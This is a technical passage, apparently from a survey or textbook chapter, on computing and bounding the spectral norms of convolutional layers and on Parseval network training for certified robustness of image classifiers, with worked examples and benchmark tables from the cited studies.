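With circular padding and stride one, each frequency response H(f) from the previous section is a matrix that acts only on the channel amplitudes of its own wave. The singular values of J are therefore those of all n² matrices H(f) together, and ‖J‖ is the largest of them.

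Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, prove this and turn it into two lines of NumPy. Their code expects a kernel with height and width first. For the order used here (output channels, input channels, height, width), it becomes:

```
H = np.fft.fft2(kernel, (n, n), axes=(2, 3)).transpose(2, 3, 0, 1)
norm = np.linalg.svd(H, compute_uv=False).max()
```

The first line pads each filter with zeros to n × n and takes its Fourier transform. The second computes n² small SVDs. The running time is proportional to n²c²(c + log n), which for the 64-channel layer is about a million times less than for the full matrix. The method returns every singular value, not only the largest, so you can check whether a layer is close to orthogonal.

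The channels have to be kept together when computing the norm. For example, a layer with one input channel and two output channels can have the one-dimensional filters (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Its K is an orthogonal matrix, with norm one. With z = e^(2πif/n), H(f) is the column (1 + z, 1 − z)/√2, and its squared length is (|1 + z|² + |1 − z|²)/2 = 2 at every frequency, so ‖J‖ = √2. Each filter alone also peaks at √2, the first for a constant input and the second for an input that alternates in sign. Combining the two peaks as if they occurred at the same frequency would give 2 instead of √2.

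The image width n must be at least the kernel width k, a condition that *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* includes in its statement of the algorithm. If n is smaller than k, NumPy crops the filter without a warning, and the computed norm can be wrong. For example, on a circular signal of length 2, both outer weights of the filter (1, 0, 1)/√2 multiply the same value, so the layer's norm is 1.414. The code keeps only the first two weights and returns 0.707.

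### What zero padding changes

Most image classifiers pad with zeros, which cuts off the waves at the edges, so the formula is no longer exact. Sedghi and colleagues treat circular padding as an approximation to zero padding.

The approximation is usually close and usually too high. Singla and Feizi measured the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with circular padding, and Grishina and colleagues measured the same network with zero padding. For the 3 × 3 layers with stride one, zero padding lowers the norm by less than 1% with 64 or 128 channels, 2% with 256, and 8 to 9% with 512. The 512-channel layers have the smallest maps (7 × 7 positions at the usual image size), where edges matter most.

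Zero padding can also raise the norm. The filter (1, 0, −1)/√2 responds most strongly to a wave that repeats every four positions. Six is not a multiple of four, so this wave does not fit evenly into six circular positions, and the circular norm is 1.225. With zero padding, the norm for six positions is 1.274. A certificate for a zero-padded layer that used the circular norm for the same n would therefore underestimate the layer's norm.

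A slightly larger circular grid removes the problem. If the n × n image is placed on a circular grid at least n + k − 1 wide in each direction, with zeros everywhere else, windows that reach past the edge of the image cover zeros, as they do under zero padding. The zero-padded J is therefore a block of the larger circular J, so its norm is no greater than that of the larger matrix. In the code above, the only change needed is to replace (n, n) with (n + k − 1, n + k − 1). For the filter (1, 0, −1)/√2 on six positions, the circular grid has eight positions and the bound is 1.414.

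*Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) adjusts the circular singular values to approximate the zero-padded ones. This makes the list as a whole more accurate, but the approximation can be too high or too low.

### What stride changes

A layer with stride s computes only every s-th output in each direction, so its J consists of some of the rows of the stride-one J. The stride-one norm is therefore an upper bound, though often a loose one. In the same ResNet-18, the four layers with stride two and windows larger than 1 × 1 have norms that are 51% to 60% of the values the Fourier method gives for stride one.

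Computing the exact norm of a strided convolution requires regrouping the input. With stride two in one dimension, the filter (a, b, c) computes a·x₀ + b·x₁ + c·x₂, then a·x₂ + b·x₃ + c·x₄, so a and c multiply even-numbered inputs and b multiplies odd-numbered ones. Putting the even and odd inputs in separate channels turns the layer into an ordinary stride-one convolution, with the filter (a, c) on the even channel and (b, 0) on the odd one. For (1, 2, 1)/√6 on a circle of four inputs, the response is the row (1 + z, 2)/√6 with z = 1 or z = −1. Its lengths are 1.155 and 0.816. The norm is the larger of these, 1.155, compared with 1.633 at stride one.

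*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that no practical way was yet known to list all the singular values of a strided layer. Grishina and colleagues credit *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) with extending the Fourier formula to any stride. For a two-dimensional layer with stride s and kernel width k, the extension regroups the layer into one with s² times as many input channels and a kernel of width k/s, rounded up.

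### Power iteration, an estimate from below

Power iteration estimates ‖J‖ without a formula for J. It starts with any image and alternates between applying the layer, without its bias, and applying the transpose of J, which deep-learning libraries provide as transposed convolution. Each application stretches the components of the image with large singular values more than the rest, so the image gradually approaches the one that J stretches most. The factor by which an application changes the image's length is the current estimate of ‖J‖.

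This example uses the filter (1, 2, 1)/√6 on a circle of four positions, with the window centred on each one, and starts from a single pixel. This J is symmetric, so both steps use the same matrix. The table shows the vectors scaled to small whole numbers.

| Vector before the step | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0, 1) | 1.414 |
| (3, 2, 1, 2) | 1.563 |
| (5, 4, 3, 4) | 1.614 |
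| (9, 8, 7, 8) | 1.628 |

The first estimate is the filter's own norm, because a single-pixel input produces an output that contains each weight once. The estimates then rise towards 1.633 as the vector approaches a constant, the input that this smoothing filter amplifies most.

Any error in the estimate is an underestimate, because ‖J‖ is by definition the largest stretch of any vector. The rate at which the error shrinks depends on the two largest distinct singular values. Here they are 1.633 and 0.816, and each application reduces the error to about a quarter, the square of their ratio. If they differed by only 1%, each application would remove about 2% of the error. If the starting image is (1, 0, −1, 0), the estimate in this example stays at 0.816 however many applications follow, because that image contains none of the constant wave. A random start almost certainly avoids this, but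 it cannot guarantee how close the estimate is after a given number of applications.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) tested how fast power iteration converges on 100 random matrices of 2,000 × 1,000. Such matrices are hard for power iteration because they have many singular values just below the largest. It needed at least 90 iterations, and sometimes 5,000, to reach machine precision, and going from 10 iterations to 100 reduced the error only about tenfold. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) built J in full for zero-padded layers with up to 32 channels and found that power iteration's estimate was still below the true norm after 100 iterations.

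Unlike the Fourier method, power iteration runs the layer with the padding, stride and image size the network actually uses, so its only error comes from stopping early.

### Four reshapings of the kernel

The previous section bounded ‖J‖ by k times ‖K‖ for k × k windows and stride one. Singla and Feizi get three more bounds of the same kind by reshaping the kernel into other matrices. Each matrix has the output channels in its rows and the input channels in its columns. The kernel's height and width can each join either side, which gives four matrices. K is the one in which both join the input channels.

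The same argument gives a bound for each of the four reshapings. H(f) is a sum of the kernel's c × c slices, one for each position in the window, each multiplied by a complex factor of size one. We can collect these factors into a block of rows that multiplies the reshaped kernel from the left and a block of columns that multiplies it from the right. The k factors for the height contribute a norm of √k, and so do the k factors for the width. Therefore ‖H(f)‖ is at most √k · √k = k times the norm of the reshaped kernel, and the smallest of the four products is the best bound.

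The differences can be large. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 filter with 1/√3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has ‖K‖ = 1, so the bound from K is 3. If the height forms the rows and the width the columns, the reshaped kernel is the filter itself, which is the identity matrix divided by √3. Its norm is 0.577, so the bound is 1.732, which is exactly ‖J‖ under circular padding.

For the 7 × 7 layer of ResNet-18, the four bounds are 28.9, 46.4, 47.3 and 77.3, while the true stride-one norm is 15.9. For the sixteen 3 × 3 layers, the smallest bound is between 1.02 and 1.55 times the true norm. This ratio grows with window size. For random kernels with 64 channels, Singla and Feizi report a ratio of 1.38 for 2 × 2 windows and 2.55 for 7 × 7 windows.

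These bounds don't depend on the size of the image, and Delattre and colleagues credit Yi with a proof that they also hold for zero padding. However, Singla and Feizi compute the norms of the reshaped matrices by power iteration, which can give values that are too low. For one layer of ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues got 2.03 for this upper bound, below their reference value of 2.05. Grishina and colleagues got 89.98 instead of 90.12 for a random 3 × 3 kernel with stride four. In the second case the windows don't overlap, so the exact bound equals the true norm and the computed value is below it. A full SVD of each reshaped matrix avoids this error and is practical for a final check, since even with 512 channels the largest matrix has 512 rows and 4,608 columns.

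### Gram iteration, a bound from above at every step

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Gram iteration tightens this bound by repeatedly replacing the matrix G with its conjugate transpose times G. Each step squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the sum. Taking the corresponding root of the Frobenius norm returns the bound to the original scale.

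For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the successive bounds are

(2² + 1²)^(1/2) = 2.236,

(2⁴ + 1⁴)^(1/4) = 2.031,

(2⁸ + 1⁸)^(1/8) = 2.001.

Each step of Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the spectral norm, and the error falls much faster than in power iteration because the exponent on the singular values doubles at every step. Gram iteration has no random start, so the same matrix always gives the same bound. In the test on 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, it always reached machine precision in fewer than 15 iterations. The numbers would otherwise soon overflow, so the algorithm divides by the Frobenius norm at each step and multiplies the accumulated factors back at the end, without which the result would not be a guaranteed upper bound.

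For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply this to all n² matrices H(f) at once and take the largest result. Like the Fourier method, theirs assumes circular padding and stride one, but it replaces the SVDs with matrix products, which graphics processors compute much faster.

For a matrix of rank r, the bound after m squarings is too high by at most a factor of r^(1/2^(m+1)). The error is largest when all nonzero singular values are equal, as in the orthogonal layers that certified classifiers often use. For r = 64 the factor is then 1.067 after five squarings and 1.002 after ten. Over twenty such layers, an excess of 6.7% each would make the bound on L 3.7 times too large, so it is worth using a few more squarings for the final certificate than the five to seven in the experiments.

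In 2024 Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen extended the method to zero padding. They repeatedly convolve the kernel with itself, rather than squaring frequency matrices, and then take the largest sum of absolute weights for any one channel. For the filter (1, 1, −1)/√3, the sum of absolute weights is 1.732. Convolving the filter with its mirror image gives (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1)/3, whose absolute weights sum to 5/3. The square root of 5/3 is 1.291, which is already the filter's largest response at any frequency. The bound holds for images of every size. Grishina and colleagues object to the method's memory use, because the kernel nearly doubles in width at each step, growing from 3 to 129 in six steps.

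For large images, the same paper gives a shortcut: run Gram iteration on a smaller grid of n₀ × n₀ frequencies and multiply the result by (1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t). Here t − 1 is the number of squarings and α is 2^t · ⌊k/2⌋/n₀, where ⌊k/2⌋ is half the filter width, rounded down. The printed factor is too small. The theorem behind it sets α to twice the degree of a certain polynomial, divided by n₀, and that degree is 2^t · ⌊k/2⌋, so α should be twice as large. For example, the 3 × 3 filter with 1/2 in two opposite corners, −1/2 in the other two and zeros elsewhere has norm 2 on an 8 × 8 circular grid. A 6 × 6 grid with t = 1 gives 1.5, which the printed factor raises to only 1.84. Doubling α gives 2.60, a valid bound. The paper's factor for passing from circular to zero padding comes from the same inequality, so the larger circle described earlier is the safer choice.

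Delattre's doctoral thesis, *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (2025), brings this work together and also covers strided convolutions.

### The tensor-norm bound

Grishina and colleagues treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array and never flatten it. Choose one unit vector for each dimension: output channels, input channels, height and width. Multiply every weight by the four matching entries and add everything up. The tensor norm ‖K‖σ is the largest absolute value that this sum can reach over all complex unit vectors. For stride one and either kind of padding,

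‖K‖σ ≤ ‖J‖ ≤ k · ‖K‖σ.

The upper bound follows from the frequency response. The norm of H(f) is a sum of this form in which the height and width vectors are waves of length √k. Scaled to unit length, these waves are among the vectors over which ‖K‖σ is maximised. The bound is never worse than those from the four reshapings, because flattening two dimensions into one also allows vectors on the combined dimension that are not products of two separate vectors.

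For random kernels with 64 channels, the tensor bound exceeds the true norm by 4% for 3 × 3 windows and 13% for 7 × 7, while the best reshaping exceeds it by 65% and 160%. The tensor bound can be looser for trained layers, exceeding the true norm by 1% to 43% for the 3 × 3 layers of ResNet-18 with stride one. A strided layer first needs the regrouping described above, and the zeros that pad its kernel can loosen the bound. For random 5 × 5 kernels with stride four, the bound exceeds the true norm by 55%.

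The vectors in the bound have to be complex. Grishina and colleagues construct a 2 × 2 kernel with two input and two output channels for which real vectors give a bound of 4, although the layer's norm is 8.

A harder problem is that computing the bound requires finding a global maximum. The algorithm improves one of the four vectors at a time and can get stuck at a local maximum, in which case it returns too small a value. Grishina and colleagues therefore recommend several restarts. In their tables the computed value is never below the reference, which is encouraging, but the proven inequality guarantees an upper bound only if the search has found the global maximum.

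### Gaps and running times for whole networks

A bound that is a few per cent too high matters little for one layer, but the bound for the whole network is the product of the layers' bounds. Delattre and colleagues (2023) computed this product for several pretrained networks and compared it with a reference from 100 steps of power iteration with zero padding. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on one graphics processor. The last row shows an earlier closed-form bound by Araujo and colleagues.

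| Method | Product divided by reference | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power iteration, 100 steps | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fourier method with SVD | 1.47 | 185 |
| Gram iteration, 7 steps | 1.47 | 0.039 |
| Four reshapings | 88 | 0.50 |
| Closed-form bound | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.039 |

The figure of 88 agrees with Singla and Feizi's separate measurements. The ratios of their best bound to the true circular norm, multiplied over the seventeen layers with windows larger than 1 × 1, give about 60. The factor of 1.47 between circular and zero padding accounts for the rest. The closed-form bound is always valid, but it is useless here because a certified radius computed from the reshapings would be 88 times smaller than one computed from the reference.

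This agreement also suggests that the comparison ignored the strides. With the true strides and zero padding, Grishina and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures multiply to an excess of about 940 for the reshapings and about 15 for the tensor bound.

The reference value, which comes from a randomly started power iteration, is unstable in deeper networks. For ResNet-34, Delattre and colleagues report a ratio to this reference of 2.15 for the exact circular value and 1.82 for Gram iteration. Gram iteration gives an upper bound, which cannot be lower than the exact value, so the difference must come from the reference. The reported spread of 0.35 is large enough to explain it.

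Running times depend heavily on the implementation. Singla and Feizi needed between 3 and 16 seconds for the frequency matrices of a single 3 × 3 layer, even with power iteration instead of SVDs, and about 0.03 seconds for their own bound. Sedghi and colleagues, however, found the Fourier method faster than using the reshaped kernel when working with small CIFAR-10 images. Limiting the singular values after every training step took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches with the Fourier method, compared with 14,490 seconds. They attributed the difference to the ease of computing many small SVDs in parallel.

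Memory can limit which method is usable during training. Grishina and colleagues ran out of memory when they trained a ResNet-18 with the Fourier method or Gram iteration, while the tensor bound lengthened an epoch (one pass through the training data) only from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. Delattre and colleagues managed to train the same architecture with Gram iteration by using a hand-written gradient to save memory, but each epoch on CIFAR-10 took 31.9 seconds instead of 11.4.

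### Which method to use

During training the weights change at every step, and the norm estimate only has to be accurate enough to move them in the right direction. A few power iterations, starting from the previous training step's vector, take little compute and track the norm closely because the weights change slowly. An error of a few per cent affects how well the network trains, but it cannot make a later certificate false.

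The weights are fixed after training, so each layer has to be measured only once, and three minutes for a whole ResNet-18 is acceptable. For a layer with stride one, the Fourier method gives the exact norm under circular padding and, on a circle at least n + k − 1 wide, an upper bound under zero padding. For a strided layer, one can regroup the channels first or accept the stride-one value as an upper bound. If the SVDs take too long, Gram iteration with ten or more squarings gives nearly the same norm without underestimating it.

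The certificate uses the upper bound, but power iteration is a useful check because it gives a lower bound on the norm. If power iteration returns 1.62 and the upper bound is 1.64, the true norm lies between them, and a better method could lower the bound by at most 0.02. If power iteration returns a value above the upper bound by more than rounding can explain, the code for the upper bound contains an error.

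## Parseval networks: training weights towards a tight frame

Cisse and colleagues try to keep each layer's norm small during training. After every ordinary training step, they move each weight matrix slightly towards one with orthonormal rows (rows of length one at right angles to each other). All the singular values of such a matrix are one, and its columns form a Parseval tight frame, which gives the method its name.

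### Three vectors in the plane

A Parseval tight frame is a set of vectors whose squared inner products with any vector x sum to the squared length of x. Two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane have this property by Pythagoras' theorem. Three vectors also have it if their directions are 120 degrees apart and each has length √(2/3):

(0.816, 0), (−0.408, 0.707), (−0.408, −0.707).

For example, their inner products with (3, 4) are 2.449, 1.604 and −4.053. The squares are 6.00, 2.57 and 16.43, which sum to 25, or 3² + 4². Three unit vectors in the same directions would give 37.5, which is why the vectors are scaled by √(2/3).

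Now write the three vectors as the columns of a matrix:

```
W = [ 0.816  -0.408  -0.408 ]
    [ 0       0.707  -0.707 ]
```

The inner products of the columns of W with x are the entries of Wᵀx, whose squared length is xᵀWWᵀx. This equals the squared length of x for every x exactly when WWᵀ = I. The entries of WWᵀ are also the inner products of the rows of W, so WWᵀ = I means that the rows are orthonormal.

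A layer with these weights maps three-dimensional vectors to two-dimensional ones. It never lengthens a vector, but it can shorten one. For example, it maps (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0).

Cisse and colleagues print the condition as WᵀW ≈ I for matrices with at most as many rows as columns, but it cannot hold when there are fewer rows than columns. In the example, WᵀW is a 3 × 3 matrix of rank two, while the 3 × 3 identity has rank three. Cisse and colleagues evidently meant WWᵀ, because they describe the rows as orthonormal and give the identity one row per output. The printed form is correct for the transposed matrix, and Unser and Ducotterd (2024) define tight frames this way in *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks*, with AᵀA = I for matrices A that have at least as many rows as columns.

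The slip does no harm in training, because the penalties ‖WᵀW − I‖² and ‖WWᵀ − I‖², measured in the Frobenius norm, differ only by a constant (the number of columns minus the number of rows) and so have the same gradient. It does matter if someone uses the penalty to check the norm of a trained layer. Let r be the Frobenius norm of WWᵀ − I. Every squared singular value of W is at most 1 + r, so ‖W‖ is at most √(1 + r). For a filter matrix with 64 exactly orthonormal rows and 576 columns, r is zero and the bound is one. If WᵀW were used instead, r would be 22.6 and the bound 4.9.

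Luo and colleagues repeat the penalty as printed and write that minimising it ensures a spectral norm of at most one. Reducing the correct penalty to zero would ensure this, but Parseval training takes only one small step towards zero after each weight update.

### The update and its effect on singular values

Training repeats three steps for every batch of images:

1. Change all the weights by an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss.
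2. In each hidden layer, replace W with (1 + b)W − bWWᵀW, where b is a small positive number.
3. Adjust the weights of each residual sum so that none is negative and they add up to one.

The second step is a short gradient step on the penalty ‖WWᵀ − I‖². Minimising the penalty completely after every batch would take a lot of computation and, as Cisse and colleagues note, might move the weights far from where the first step put them.

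To see the effect of the update, write W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. Then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ. The update therefore leaves U and V unchanged and moves each singular value s separately:

s becomes (1 + b)s − bs³.

If b is small, values between zero and one rise and values above one fall. The table compares b = 0.0003, which Cisse and colleagues used for the CIFAR datasets, with b = 0.5.

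| Singular value before | After one update, b = 0.0003 | After one update, b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50011 | 0.6875 |
| 0.9 | 0.90005 | 0.9855 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.09993 | 0.9845 |

The derivative of the new value with respect to s is 1 + b − 3b = 1 − 2b at s = 1, so each update multiplies a small deviation from one by 1 − 2b. At b = 0.0003, a deviation takes about 1,155 updates to halve if nothing else changes it, or about three passes through the 50,000 CIFAR training images in batches of 128. Small singular values recover even more slowly, and raising one from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 13,500 updates, or 35 passes.

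In practice the classification loss acts on the weights at the same time. A singular value of 1.02 falls by only 0.000012 per update, so it stays at 1.02 if the gradient steps raise it by that much on average. The pull towards one becomes stronger relative to the loss late in training, because the step size for the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.0008 over the 200 passes while b stays fixed. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Cisse and colleagues found the singular values tightly concentrated around one, and they report similar results for convolutional networks. Ordinary training gave a wide spread, with nearly as many small values as large ones.

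With b = 0.5 the update is Björck orthogonalisation, as Brau and colleagues point out. The slope at one is then zero, so a singular value's distance from one roughly squares at each step: 0.9 becomes 0.9855 and then 0.9997. Since 1.5s − 0.5s³ lies between −1 and 1 for every s from 0 to 2, a single update turns any matrix of norm at most two into one of norm at most one. Applying it once after training would therefore bring the norm of every hidden weight matrix to at most one, apart from rounding error. If the singular values were already close to one, the weights would hardly change, though the accuracy would have to be measured again.

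### Updating only some of the rows

For a large fully connected layer, the product WWᵀW takes a lot of computation. Cisse and colleagues therefore allow the update to use a random subset of the rows, treated as a smaller matrix. In their fully connected networks, 30% of the rows worked well.

Using the subset reduces the computation to about 0.3² = 9% of the full update, because inner products are computed only between sampled rows. It also slows the correction, because the update corrects a pair of non-perpendicular rows only when the sample contains both, which happens in about 9% of updates. The method therefore saves computation mostly by correcting less often. For convolution layers, Cisse and colleagues found that the full update added negligible computation, because the filter matrices are small.

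### Convex combinations in place of residual sums

A 28-layer wide residual network, the type that Cisse and colleagues trained on CIFAR, has twelve residual blocks. If every branch has Lipschitz constant one, summing the branches in each block gives a bound of 2¹² = 4,096 on the network's Lipschitz constant, while taking convex combinations keeps the bound at one.

Gradient descent updates the two weights of each combination, and step 3 then moves them to the nearest pair that satisfies the constraint. It does this by subtracting the same number from both weights and setting any negative result to zero. For example, (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.4), and (1.3, 0.1) becomes (1, 0), which switches the second branch off.

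The new bound is valid but can be loose. If the two branches give perpendicular outputs of equal length, their average is 0.707 times as long as either output. An input for which this happens in all twelve blocks shrinks to 1/64 of its length.

### The convolution rule

For a convolution, Cisse and colleagues apply the update to the filter matrix K. Orthonormal rows give ‖K‖ = 1, but the norm of the layer's Jacobian J can be as large as √k for a one-dimensional kernel of width k. They therefore divide the output by √k, which guarantees ‖J‖ ≤ 1.

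*Parseval Networks* derives the rule only in one dimension, where the divisor is √k. For k × k windows, the divisor is k. Applying the one-dimensional formula to a 3 × 3 kernel would mean dividing by √3 instead of 3, which could leave the layer with a norm of 1.73.

Two layers of width two show how differently the rule can turn out. In the first, one input channel feeds two output channels with the filters (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The rows of K are orthonormal, and ‖J‖ = √2, as the previous section calculated. Dividing by √2 gives the filters (1, 1)/2 and (1, −1)/2. For a window containing a and b, the two outputs are (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, and their squares sum to (a² + b²)/2. With circular padding every input value appears in two windows, so the squares of all outputs sum to the squared length of the input. Applied to (1, 2, 3, 4), the layer gives

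(1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5),

whose squares sum to 27 + 3 = 30, as do those of the input. The layer preserves every length.

The second layer has the single filter (1, 0). Its K also has one row of length one, but the layer only copies or shifts its input, so ‖J‖ is already one. Dividing by √2 reduces it to 0.707. Ten such layers in sequence have a true Lipschitz constant of 1/32, but the rule still gives a bound of L = 1. The division has shrunk the margin by a factor of 32, so the certified radius is 32 times smaller than it could be.

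The rule is exact for the first layer because its K is square. An orthogonal K preserves the length of each window, so the only correction needed is to divide out the overlap between windows. The same holds for any K with orthonormal columns. A 3 × 3 layer can have such a K only if it has at least nine times as many output channels as input channels, but most hidden layers have equal numbers of each.

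In a layer with equally many input and output channels, stride one and circular padding, J is square. If the rows of K are orthonormal, every row of J has length one, so the squared singular values of J average exactly one. Dividing J by three reduces this average to 1/9, so the layer typically shrinks an image of random noise to a third of its length. The layer's norm is between 1/3 and 1. For random orthonormal rows and many channels, random matrix theory gives a norm of about 0.63. The bound for ten such layers would then be about a hundred times the product of their true norms.

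*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* describes a stricter variant called reshaped kernel orthogonalisation, which makes the rows of K exactly orthonormal. This removes any error in ‖K‖, but the gap between K and J remains.

### Accuracy under a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They compared three versions: an ordinary network with weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout; a network with the orthogonality update alone; and the full method, which also uses convex combinations.

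The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then changes every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The attack's strength is given as a signal-to-noise ratio, 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a lower ratio means a larger perturbation. At a ratio of 33, the l2 norm of the image is about 45 times that of the perturbation. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR image has an l2 norm of 27.7, so its perturbation would have a norm of 0.62, more than four times the common test radius of 36/255. If the ratio applies to normalised images, the perturbation's norm is roughly half that.

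The table gives the accuracy in per cent for networks trained without adversarial examples.

| Dataset and network | No attack | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonality only | 95.82 | 91.85 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
| CIFAR-10, full Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
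| CIFAR-100, orthogonality only | 81.07 | 70.33 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| CIFAR-100, full Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| SVHN, orthogonality only | 97.91 | 97.55 | 93.73 | 89.09 |
| SVHN, full Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

The full method was more accurate than the ordinary network under every attack in the table. It raised accuracy most on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40, by 10.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, it raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, while orthogonality alone lowered it by 5.8. The convex combinations therefore matter most against the stronger attacks on CIFAR. On SVHN, orthogonality alone did slightly better than the full method at ratios of 40 and 33.

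Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks also outperform ordinary ones on clean images in all three datasets. But in their SVHN results, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 98.38% against 98.13% for the full method. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 95.63% to 96.28%, a difference of 65 of the 10,000 test images. They don't report how much accuracy varied over repeated runs.

Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, had a much larger effect at the strongest attack. It raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 67.21% to 84.87% at a ratio of 33. Adding the full Parseval method gave 84.53%, so combining the methods brought no further gain. On CIFAR-100 the combination reached 39.56%, compared with 51.78% for adversarial training alone. Against weaker attacks the combination was usually better. Both training and testing used one-step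 attacks, so these figures may overstate the resistance to stronger ones.

The constraint also spread the activations in the hidden layers of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network over more dimensions. In the fourth layer, about 0.5% of the dimensions captured 99% of the variance in an ordinary network, compared with 56% in the Parseval network. Cisse and colleagues interpret this as better use of the network's capacity. Tsuzuku and colleagues object that a layer whose singular values are all close to one cannot discard irrelevant features, and that these features may cause adversarial examples. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

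### What a certificate would still need

The experiments measure accuracy under one attack and give no certified radii. The theory behind them concerns the average loss. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε can raise the usual log-loss by at most √2·L·ε. Tsuzuku and colleagues object that bounding a continuous loss does not rule out a change of prediction, which is discontinuous. The bound still places a loose limit on the error rate, because a wrong prediction has a log-loss of at least ln 2 = 0.693. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, an attacker can therefore cause at most a fraction (average loss + 0.2)/0.693 of the images to be misclassified. This limit gives no certified radius for any single image.

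Turning a trained Parseval network into a certified one requires a valid bound for every operation between the pixels and the scores.

| Part of the network | What Parseval training provides | What the certificate needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden weights | Singular values near one | An upper bound on each layer's norm |
| Convex combinations | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Nothing further |
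| Last layer | Weight decay | Its norm, or the distances between its rows |
| Batch normalisation, if present | No control | The largest channel factor |
| Scaling of the input | No control | One divided by the smallest scale |

It is not enough for the norms of the hidden weights to be near one. If each of 28 layers has a norm of 1.02, the product is 1.74, and a radius computed with L = 1 could be 1.74 times too large. For convolutions, measuring ‖J‖ instead of assuming it is one may well give a larger certified radius, because the division by k often leaves ‖J‖ well below one.

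Cisse and colleagues normalised each channel of the CIFAR images by its mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation is typically about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, so dividing by it multiplies the Lipschitz constant by about four.

It is unclear whether the original Parseval networks used batch normalisation. Cisse and colleagues mention it only for the ordinary models, and for the Parseval models they give only the value of b. They contrast the training speed of Parseval networks with that of ordinary networks "trained with batch normalization and dropout", which could suggest that the Parseval networks had neither. However, Tsuzuku and colleagues write that Cisse and colleagues used batch normalisation in their experiments, and so they kept it in their own Parseval models. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues likewise write in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*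 (2019) that the method disregards batch normalisation layers.

If the network had batch normalisation layers, they could have undone the convolution rule. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation. When it directly follows a convolution, dividing the convolution's output by three also divides the standard deviation by three, so the two changes cancel and the network computes almost the same function as without the rule. The factor of three reappears in the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation layer, which a product of weight norms alone does not include.

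### Later tests by other groups

*Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) compares methods using ten networks per method, each with a different random seed. All are 18-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation before nearly every convolution. The Parseval version used b = 0.01, at which a small deviation halves in 34 updates instead of 1,155, and fixed both weights of every residual sum at 0.5. Parseval training again improved clean accuracy. The networks most robust to both the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack combined Parseval training with a second regulariser that limits how much each layer changes the distances between classes.

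The appendix to that paper gives the divisor for convolutions as √(2kₛ + 1), where kₛ is the kernel size. For 3 × 3 windows, this is √7 ≈ 2.65 if kₛ is three, or √3 ≈ 1.73 if kₛ is one, as in Cisse and colleagues' notation. Both are less than three, so the formula would not guarantee a layer norm of at most one even without batch normalisation.

The 2019 study reused these networks and tested them on images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Parseval training lowered the error on clean images from 11.9% to 10.2%, and on corrupted images from 31.6% to 30.5%. Corruption therefore raised the error slightly more for the Parseval network (20.3 points) than for the ordinary one (19.7). Parseval training also lowered the network's estimated rate of change near the training images. But the network's training loss could approach zero, which Lassance and colleagues take as evidence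 that its global Lipschitz constant was not small, because some CIFAR images from different classes are too close together for a network with a small constant to separate them so sharply. They attribute the failure to keep the constant small to the uncounted batch normalisation and the very small b.

Tsuzuku and colleagues ran the strongest attack of the three studies. They trained 16-layer wide residual networks on SVHN with b = 0.0001, the same value Cisse and colleagues used. They then attacked the networks with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for small l2 perturbations that change the prediction. The table gives the percentage accuracy at three l2 perturbation sizes.

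| Size of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 |

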